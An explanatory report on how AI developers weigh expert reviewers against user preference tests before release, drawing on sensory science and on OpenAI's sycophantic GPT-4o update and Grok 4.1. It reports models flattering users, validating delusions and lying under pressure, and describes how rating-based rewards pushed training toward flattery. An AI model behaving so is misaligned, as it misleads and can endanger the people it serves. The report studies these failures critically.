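# Weighing expert reviewers against user preference data when deciding whether to release an AI model

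## Two kinds of evidence: trained panels and user preference

Before releasing a new version of an AI model, a developer usually has two kinds of human evidence about it. A few experienced reviewers have spent time with it and judged its behaviour against the developer's standards, and a sample of ordinary users has shown, through ratings or choices, whether they prefer it to the old version. The decision is hard when the users prefer the new version and the reviewers object. The developer must then either release a model that its reviewers think is faulty or withhold one that users like because a few colleagues object. Food companies have long tested products with both trained tasters and consumers, and specialists in sensory science, the discipline behind these tests, have firm views on which questions each group can answer.

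### The checks before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how a ChatGPT update reaches users. In the year before publication, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT‑4o, each combining many small training changes that staff had often tested separately. Every candidate update went through four kinds of checks.

In offline evaluations, staff run the candidate model, without users, on fixed sets of prompts that cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Someone has to judge beforehand which prompts to include and what counts as a good answer. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

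Hands-on expert review is much less formal. OpenAI's internal experts spend a good deal of time talking to the candidate model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests and user tests miss. They are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave, almost by heart. They judge whether the replies come across as helpful, respectful and consistent with that document, and OpenAI expects them to use taste as well as rules.

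Safety evaluations mostly concern direct harm. Staff check whether the model would help a malicious user and how it answers questions about suicide or health. In 2025, failing these checks could block a launch, while tests for deception and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) mainly served to track progress. People inside and outside the company also red-team the most capable models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses.

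The last step is a small A/B test with users, which staff run once they believe the candidate is an improvement. Some users get the new version, and the company compares aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

Other developers divide the work a little differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the human red teamers belong to specialist teams outside the model development team. OpenAI's vibe checkers are model designers, but the company also invites outside subject-matter experts to try its models on real tasks from their fields.

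OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check that needs hardly any human judges. Staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the candidate write a new one. Automated tools then search the new replies for undesired behaviour and estimate how often it will occur after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. No user reads the new replies, so the method does not show whether users like them.

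The expert review and the A/B test are the only two checks in which people judge a model's everyday manner as a whole. They are also the two most likely to give opposite results.

### Analytic and hedonic tests

Sensory scientists divide their methods into analytic and hedonic tests. Analytic tests establish what properties a product has, how strong they are, or whether two products differ. Hedonic tests measure how much people like a product, or which of several they prefer. *Quantitative Sensory Analysis* (Lawless, 2013) describes the standard methods of both types, three of which are most relevant here.

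The triangle test is a common way to find out whether a difference exists. Suppose a biscuit maker has switched to a cheaper cocoa. Each panellist gets three biscuits under random three-digit codes, two from one recipe and one from the other, and picks the odd one out. "I can't tell" is not an allowed answer, so a person who tastes no difference guesses, and guesses right one time in three. Panels run from about 40 to 80 people, often company employees. If X of the N panellists answer correctly, the analyst accepts that there is a difference when

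(X − N/3 − 0.5) / √(N × 1/3 × 2/3) ≥ 1.645

where 1.645 limits the risk of mistaking guesswork for perception to about 5%. With 60 panellists, guessing alone yields 20 correct answers on average, and the formula requires 27. Such a result is good evidence that some people can taste the change. It gives no clue to what has changed, or whether anyone minds. A result below 27 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a careless test or too small a panel can also hide a real difference.

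Descriptive analysis measures what a product is like. A trained panel rates each property of the product on its own scale. Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science*, examined 179 trained panels from recent papers and found that almost two thirds had between 8 and 12 members. Lawless prints a sample ballot for peanut butter with 19 scales, including visible oil, roasted aroma, stickiness and lingering bitterness, but none for liking. In one common form of training, the panellists first taste a wide range of products together and agree on words for what they perceive. They remove vague terms, terms that blend several sensations (often "creaminess") and terms that express a like or dislike. Some panels also learn the strength scales from reference samples, so that a 2, for example, means the intensity of a 2% sugar solution.

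Measuring liking takes more people than a trained panel does, but far less preparation. To learn whether cereal buyers would accept a less sugary recipe, a company recruits regular cereal eaters, typically 100 or more per product. They taste the new recipe and choose one of nine phrases, from "dislike extremely" (scored 1) to "like extremely" (scored 9). This is the nine-point hedonic scale, which the US Army developed and which is still the usual one. In a preference test, people instead try two products and say which they like better, much as a chatbot user does when choosing between two answers. Companies commonly use 300 or more people when a preference test is meant to support an advertising claim.

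In all of these methods, the tasters do not know which sample is the new product, and they record their judgements separately, usually in partitioned booths. Descriptive panellists talk freely while they are learning the vocabulary but stop once measurement begins.

### Who may answer which question

The traditional rule is that trained assessors do analytic tests and ordinary consumers do hedonic ones. In *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, Ares and Varela call this rule one of the central dogmas of their field.

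Researchers are not supposed to ask trained assessors what they like, because training changes the way people taste. An ordinary eater has a quick overall reaction, which Lawless calls "yum or yuck". A trained assessor has learned to set that reaction aside and assess each attribute of the product separately. Panellists also don't have to be people who buy the product, as long as they don't object to eating it. Even if their tastes were ordinary, ten people would be too few to represent a market. Food researchers still break the rule fairly often. Djekic and colleagues reviewed papers that used trained panels and found that 15.6% of them included hedonic tests, which measure liking, without giving a rationale.

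The opposite ban, on asking consumers for technical measurements, exists largely because consumers share no technical vocabulary. A word like "astringency" means little to people who have not learned it from examples. Consumers also use rating scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8. And nobody has screened their senses, which matters because about 30% of volunteers for trained panels fail the entry requirements, according to a standard textbook that Ares and Varela cite.

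*Experts versus Consumers* (Moskowitz, 1996) challenged this ban. Experts and consumers rated 37 sauces on the same sensory attributes, and the two sets of ratings correlated highly across the products. Moskowitz concluded that consumers can validly rate sensory properties. Other sensory scientists criticised the paper sharply, and the argument went on for some two decades. A correlation across 37 products can be high because both groups get the large differences right, so it does not show that consumers would notice a small change between two nearly identical sauces. An AI developer comparing an update with the version it replaces often needs to detect a similarly small change.

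Ares and Varela, writing about twenty years after Moskowitz, mostly side with him. They accept that individual consumers are erratic. In one study of vanilla milk desserts, which Ares co-authored, the great majority of consumers could not use an unmarked line scale to indicate differences in texture, but the group's average ratings separated the desserts in the same way as a trained panel's. Their remedy is to give consumers tasks that suit them. People who cannot place "creaminess" on a scale can still rank samples, tick the words that apply from a list, or sort products by similarity. In most studies, these methods gave results comparable to those of descriptive analysis.

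Consumers may notice things that trained assessors miss. Ares and Varela give the example of two cups of espresso brewed from the same coffee in different machines. A trained panel may rate the cups as equally bitter, because its members judge flavour apart from texture, or because the organisers destroyed the foam by pooling the coffee in a flask. A customer drinks the foam and coffee together and may send one cup back as too bitter, even though the panel measured its bitterness correctly.

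Ares and Varela conclude that consumers can replace trained assessors in most situations, with some exceptions. Trained assessors remain better at detecting subtle differences, and their ratings are easier to compare across prototypes tested months apart and easier to turn into instructions for changing a recipe. Above all, Ares and Varela doubt that consumers could ever take over quality control, where the task is to find a defect before a batch is sold, since some consumers do not notice defects and some prefer the defective sample. Pre-release review of an AI model has a good deal in common with quality control, so the work they reserve for trained people is close to what developers want from their reviewers.

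The other ban is not in dispute. Ares and Varela report wide agreement that trained assessors cannot perform hedonic tests. They also caution that a difference only a sensitive panel can detect may not matter to anyone else, so consumer tests are still needed to find out whether consumers perceive it and whether it changes what they like.

### How AI review departs from the rule

AI developers put both kinds of question to the same reviewers. OpenAI describes its expert testers as answering both in a single activity. They consider whether a reply is consistent with the Model Spec, which is an analytic question with a written standard, and whether the model feels right in use, which is at least partly a hedonic question.

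Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) also mixes descriptions with preferences. One section collects impressions from staff in various roles. Some are descriptions that a colleague could check by counting, such as that the model writes densely, uses Commonwealth spellings and often uses the word "wedge". Others are reactions, such as that its advice feels as warm as a trusted friend's or that it is funnier than earlier models. Staff agreed that the model wrote densely, but some found the text quick to read and others struggled to unpack it. A trained panel could have settled whether the writing was dense, but finding out whether people liked it would have needed many more readers. Anthropic labels the whole section illustrative and does not count it as evidence for or against the formal evaluations.

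The same mixture is common outside the large laboratories. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people, nearly all technical users, and collected 40 public reports in which writers compared models by trying them out. When asked how they judge a model's output, 92% of respondents chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own way of working. Unlike correctness, fit depends on the person, so a tester who reports only an overall winner has merged the two. Putting a number on the impression does not separate them. One practitioner in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how teams evaluate products built on language models, described a systematic scoring routine but conceded that it was still "based on vibes".

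Itzhak and colleagues also had language models compare two AI models' answers to the same coding prompts from the viewpoint of four imagined users. The judges preferred one model's answers in 3% of comparisons when imagining a beginner and 91% when imagining an advanced programmer. Because the judges were simulated, these figures can't be taken as the preferences of real people. Still, they illustrate how badly a team of expert designers could misjudge what beginners like, even if they all agreed.

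AI reviewers also differ from trained panels. A reviewer who spends days with a release candidate knows that it is the release candidate, so their judgement cannot be blind. AI reviewers are more like traditional coffee or wine tasters. As Ares and Varela describe them, these tasters have great experience of one product but have usually not been formally selected or trained as assessors. They work alone or in small groups, don't check their scales against one another, and often know something about the sample in advance. Calling a reviewer an "expert" therefore does not make them equivalent to a calibrated panel.

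There is still a case for letting reviewers report feelings. A ballot covers only the properties that someone thought to list, and Ares and Varela warn that trained panels sometimes drop an attribute because it does not distinguish the samples, even though it drives what consumers like or reject. Reviewers giving open-ended impressions can report a fault that nobody has written a test for yet. But these impressions are ambiguous, because "This feels wrong" may mean that the model departs from its specification, which a few practised reviewers are well placed to detect, or that the reviewer dislikes its manner, which is one opinion to set beside those of thousands of users. OpenAI had to weigh such a warning in April 2025, when some of its expert testers reported that an update to GPT‑4o "felt" slightly off, while users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

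## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update anyway. It started sending the new version to users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call".

That post-mortem is one of two main sources for the episode. The other is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. According to both sources, the company sided with the users over the reviewers, but the two accounts differ on how clear the reviewers' warning was.

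### Launch and rollback

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Engineers built many candidates from slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these with some of its users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out, and the company chose it for release.

OpenAI expected few people to notice much difference. In its release note for 25 April, it mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining about flattery almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

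Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects several users' reports. One user reported telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking out. Another reported that during an hour-long conversation the model began to insist they were a messenger from God. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had reinforced their anger and doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

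Staff spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback. Late on Sunday they tried to limit the damage quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. They began the full rollback on Monday 28 April, and it took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable while switching versions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's most vocal users. Neither they nor OpenAI reports ratings from the wider public for those few days, so the average user may have liked HH until it was withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew the model because it did not behave as the company wanted. The reviewers were there to judge whether it did, and on that question they were right.

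### How user ratings weakened the check on flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Different signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the developers include and how much weight they give each one.

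For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes give better ratings to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

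OpenAI has not published the weights of the reward signals, but invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model drafts one candid reply and one flattering reply. The primary signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering one 6. The signal based on user ratings gives them 4 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the candid reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If user ratings count for 30%, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal's scores have not changed.

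The ratings were probably not the only cause. HH also included changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, along with fresher training data and other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

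OpenAI employees stressed different causes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH after its withdrawal concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The Georgetown brief quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. It also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who blamed a system message with unintended effects. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix. None of these explanations includes an experiment that removes one factor at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

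### What the checks showed before launch

HH did well in the offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, and it scored well on safety. But none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and a model can pass checks for direct harm and still praise a terrible business plan. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

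The A/B test was favourable too. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Turley's team had come to treat the return rate as an important measure, and an OpenAI spokesperson defended it to the reporters as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Neither source gives the test's number of users, its length or the size of the preference. OpenAI later admitted that the test lacked the signals to measure sycophancy in enough detail.

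The test was also partly circular, because OpenAI had trained HH on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help measure whether users liked it. If HH had learned in training to win approval through flattery, the ratings would have shown this as an improvement. An offline evaluation for flattery would have been an independent check.

Only the testers in the hands-on review objected. OpenAI then had to decide whether their "subjective flags", as it called them, justified withholding an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. It launched the update, HH, because users had responded well to it.

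### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, but OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. It attributes this to some testers being more concerned about tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which ran the vibe check. A team member told them the team had said HH felt off, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. They also report what was wrong with HH, which was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

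Both accounts could be accurate. Members of the team may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without naming it in their formal review, or the channel may have been part of the longer-running discussion that OpenAI mentions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the channel before the launch in their narrative but don't date it. They also don't make clear whether reviewers described HH's fault so precisely at the time.

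Neither source is neutral. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and had reason to make the warning seem faint. The employees' account appeared in November, when everyone knew what had been wrong with HH, and people can easily remember a vague doubt as a precise one. Internal records may yet show how clear the warning was. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that covers records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

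Vague unease calls for a different response from a named fault. If the reviewers could say only that HH felt off, OpenAI needed to find out what they had noticed. Staff could have asked the reviewers for the conversations that bothered them, given the old version the same prompts and looked for a pattern. If this had shown only that the reviewers disliked the new style, the users' opinion should have counted for more.

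If the reviewers had said that HH flattered people, staff would have had much less left to find out. Under the Model Spec, models should not be sycophantic, so the objection would have been more than a matter of taste. Staff could have given both versions the same bad business plans and counted how often each one praised them. The A/B result would also have been weak evidence against the reviewers' objection, because users could be expected to rate a flattering model highly.

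The two accounts also suggest different lessons for the company. According to OpenAI, its reviewers sensed a fault but did not identify it, and the company needed a better way to turn impressions into findings. According to the employees, the reviewers had identified the fault and the people in charge of the launch went ahead anyway.

### What OpenAI could have known at the time

HH's failure makes the decision to launch it look worse than it may have looked on 24 April. It is fairer to judge the decision by what the people who approved it knew by then, or could easily have found out.

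OpenAI had plenty of reason to think about sycophancy. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The Georgetown brief lists two publicly available sets of test material. In February 2025, members of OpenAI's model behaviour team told The Verge, a technology news site, that ChatGPT should give honest feedback instead of empty praise.

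Users were already complaining about the version then in service, which dated from 27 March. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces an X post from 18 April that said ChatGPT was suddenly "the biggest suckup I've ever met". On 21 April, three days before the rollout of HH, Ars Technica published *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025). eWeek also reported on the complaints, including Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. In March, OpenAI's leaders had received odder messages, emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it.

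OpenAI had given users' likes a larger role in training, which was another reason for caution. The Georgetown brief cites 2023 Anthropic research on preference models, which are trained to predict which replies people will like. These models often scored a convincingly written sycophantic reply above a more accurate one. Flattery was therefore one of the more predictable side effects of OpenAI's change.

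The people who approved the launch also have a partial defence. All their measurements were favourable, and they expected a fairly subtle update. If OpenAI's account is right, the reviewers had not explicitly told them that the problem was sycophancy. The public complaints could not have been about HH, which the public had not seen.

Neither OpenAI nor the New York Times reports how often the same reviewers had said that an update felt off and then seen it turn out well. Their comment on HH deserved a lot of attention if they rarely made such comments, but carried little information if they made them about every update.

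Before launching HH, OpenAI could have known that sycophancy was a real risk, that a sycophantic model might do well in an A/B test, and that none of its release tests would detect the fault. A basic test for sycophancy would probably have taken little work, because public material was available and the company was already working on such evaluations. OpenAI could not have known how badly HH would behave with hundreds of millions of people, but launching it before running such a test was still a mistake. That is true whichever account of the reviewers' warning is correct, though the mistake is harder to excuse if they had named sycophancy.

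### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI announced that it had gone back to an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify as GG, the 27 March update that users had already been complaining about. On Sunday 27 April, a day before the full rollback began, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT‑4o updates, which included GG, had made the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying, as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports.

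OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains over its predecessors in maths, science and coding. GPT‑4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT‑5 replaced it in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. They do not sort the cases by model version, so their figures cannot show how many involved GG or whether an older version would have been safer.

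The expert reviewers' opinion of GG before its release is not publicly known. In the release note for 27 March, OpenAI cited "early testers" who found the model better at understanding what they meant and slightly more concise. It did not say who these testers were or whether anyone had objected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nothing about Model Behavior's view of GG, so the team may not have objected, or may have tried and failed to stop it. Users liked GG. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted on the day of release that it had reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's choices between models' answers.

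If the reviewers approved GG, they missed or tolerated a fault in March that bothered them in April. They may have missed it because each update differed only a little from the last. The A/B test had a similar limitation, assuming it compared HH with GG, the default at the time. Measuring which of two models users prefer can't reveal that both are too sycophantic. If the reviewers instead objected to GG, OpenAI overruled them twice in about a month. Until someone reports which happened, HH is a single case in which the reviewers were right, and readers can infer little from it about how often reviewers are right.

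### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI set out its planned changes in the two explanations it published after the rollback:

- Staff would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. They would block a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
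- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process, and OpenAI would work on better tests of whether its models follow the rest of the Model Spec.
- OpenAI would improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments.
- Some updates would go through an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and comment on it before launch.
- In collecting and using feedback, the company would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It would also refine its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.
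- Users would get more control over the model's manner, including a choice of default personalities, and OpenAI would explore ways to let a broader public influence the defaults.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

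## What preference tests measure and what they miss

When OpenAI decided to launch HH, it had figures from its users and little more than impressions from its reviewers. Figures are usually the stronger evidence of which version people like better. But a preference test can miss a serious fault no matter how many people take part, partly because of how developers collect users' reactions and turn them into numbers.

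### From reactions to numbers

Most chatbot replies have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under them. The developer compares two versions by the share of clicks that are thumbs-up. Because few people click, a change in who clicks can look like a change in quality. Suppose users of the old version give 800 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80%. If the new version's warmer tone prompts another 300 satisfied users to click thumbs-up, approval rises to about 85%, even though the number of complaints hasn't changed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed a year of feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude and warned that shifts in who gave feedback might explain part of a trend they found.

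In a side-by-side test, a user sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new version wins, but analysts must decide how to treat ties. If the new version wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 62.5% without the ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a win.

Developers often convert win rates into Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. If one model wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the gap between their scores is

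400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

If two models split the votes evenly, the gap between their scores is zero. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 100 points, and a 76% win rate to about 200. For a leaderboard of many models, a program finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that nobody has compared directly.

To measure the return rate, the developer counts how many users of each version come back the next day or week. This includes the majority who never rate a response, but it doesn't show why people return. They may come back because the model helped them, because they enjoy its company, or because its first answer was wrong and they have to ask again.

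### Grok 4.1: a measured fault

In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 with a side-by-side result as one of its main selling points. The company's announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), describes a "silent rollout" in the first two weeks of that month. Without telling users, xAI sent a growing share of its traffic to preliminary builds of the new model and ran blind comparisons with the old one. Users preferred Grok 4.1 in 64.78% of the comparisons.

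A 64.78% win rate is a large margin. It corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log10(0.6478 / 0.3522), or about 106 points. On LMArena, the public leaderboard, Grok 4.1 led the best model from any other company by only 31 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons.

xAI did not publish the number of comparisons. If there were 10,000 independent ones, the 95% margin of error would be

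1.96 × √(0.6478 × 0.3522 / 10,000)

or about 0.9 percentage points. Votes from the same person tend to resemble one another, which makes the true margin wider. If 1,000 people voted ten times each, with a correlation of 0.1 between one person's votes, it would be about 1.3 points. Even so, chance could not explain the result. Users liked the new builds better.

On the same day, xAI published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which includes two tests of the model's honesty with users. In the sycophancy test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The previous model, Grok 4, had a sycophancy rate of 0.07. The rate was 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before replying and 0.23 for the version that replies directly.

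In the other test, MASK, testers pressure the model to lie, ask it separately what is true, and count how often the two answers conflict. The dishonesty rate rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for the reasoning version and 0.46 for the direct one. With MASK's 1,000 questions, a rise of 0.03 could be chance, but a rise of 0.06 is less likely to be.

xAI nevertheless wrote in the model card that training Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic had reduced its sycophancy. This can be true if other parts of the training had increased the fault by more than the corrective training removed. The company had trained the model for style and personality, using other AI models as judges, and a press report, The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, suggested that the push for emotional intelligence may have made it keener to please.

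In one of xAI's own examples, a user misses their cat. The old model offered sympathy and asked for a favourite memory. The new one added, "You gave them a good life, and they knew it." Most people would probably prefer the second reply, which is kind, but the model had no way of knowing whether the added sentence was true.

OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy when it launched HH. xAI had one showing that Grok 4.1, which users preferred to its predecessor, was also more sycophantic, and released the model anyway. Neither the announcement nor the model card explains why xAI found the increase acceptable. It is also unclear how much the sycophancy contributed to the 64.78%, since Grok 4.1 differed from its predecessor in many other ways.

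### Faults that users enjoy

User ratings of real conversations suggest that people can like replies that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to find conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the model. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where this risk was moderate or severe. But these conversations also differed from others in topic and kind of user, so the comparison cannot isolate what users were rewarding in the way an experiment can.

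*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply.

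Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the model for similar questions. In the live chats, affirmation also left people 25% more convinced that they had been in the right in the conflict and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made little difference to the ratings, so people were mostly rewarding the endorsement itself.

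In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each described a personal situation and talked briefly to three unlabelled versions of GPT‑4o, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to explain that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

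Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 1,510 participants each did ten of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as deciding how to invest money, deciding how much to give a stranger or estimating a tax bill. On each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. For some tasks they then decided alone, and for others they talked for a few minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or one with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

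The instruction made the chatbot more sycophantic. In the average conversation, 77% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 62% of the ordinary chatbot's. But participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.03 points. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this last difference was only marginally significant. The researchers carried out this choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so it had real consequences.

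The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues had a neutral version, but they made it by removing any validating language from the model's replies, so it was less affirming than an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, and made it more so. People may want a certain amount of agreement and gain nothing from more than that.

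*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT‑5.4‑mini unmodified and with instructions that made it "objective", mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In the study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the unmodified model scored 4.41 and 4.26. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly differently from the unmodified model.

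With only about 50 people per assistant, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference between the baseline and the sycophantic versions. Their instructions changed the assistants' tone as well as their agreement, so participants may have disliked the objective assistant's tone more than its disagreement. The subject may also matter, because people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on choices that touch a person's identity. Still, approval that rises and then levels off fits all four studies better than the claim that people love flattery or the claim that they see through it.

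If this is right, an A/B test is a poor way to detect sycophancy at any point on the curve. Users will prefer a more flattering update if the current version is blunter than they like, and will mark it down only slightly if the current version already flatters them as much as they want. An A/B test would need about 16,000 users in each group to reliably detect a drop as small as the 1.5 points in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Levelling off alone cannot explain why users preferred HH to a version that many of them already found too flattering, but HH also had different memory and training data, which people may have liked.

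### Faults that users cannot detect

People can only vote against mistakes they notice. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 votes that visitors to LMArena cast between April and July 2025. They picked out the mathematics questions with a definite answer, had two AI models check the replies, and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which both checkers agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

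The correct answer failed to win in about a quarter of the cases, which is still much better than guessing. The errors were concentrated in problems with complicated formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. People who ask a chatbot for such a calculation often do so because they can't easily do it themselves, which makes it hard for them to judge the result.

When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, presumably because they preferred one explanation to the other. They also picked a winner in 79% of comparisons where the prompt was just a greeting such as "hi there", although the replies were often nearly identical. A larger sample can average out the noise from choices like these, but it does not help when voters systematically prefer a clear, well-organised explanation of the wrong answer.

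Users' confidence is also an unreliable sign that a model has helped them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced their errors less, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made them more certain of their decisions. A satisfaction question would have reflected that certainty but not the errors.

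Naveed and Fain also tested their assistants on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective assistant ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. The study shows that an assistant can be this unreliable on facts and still get good ratings in a conversation where nobody checks them. It does not show that participants would have accepted so many mistakes if they had seen them, because these questions were not part of the conversations they rated.

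### Rare harms

Some faults affect so few people that an A/B test is unlikely to reveal them. Suppose that 0.1% of users come to some harm with the old version and 0.2% with the new one. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. With these rates, n is about 23,500 users per group. The developer would then expect some 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. To detect that users prefer the new version by 52% to 48%, about 4,900 comparisons would be enough.

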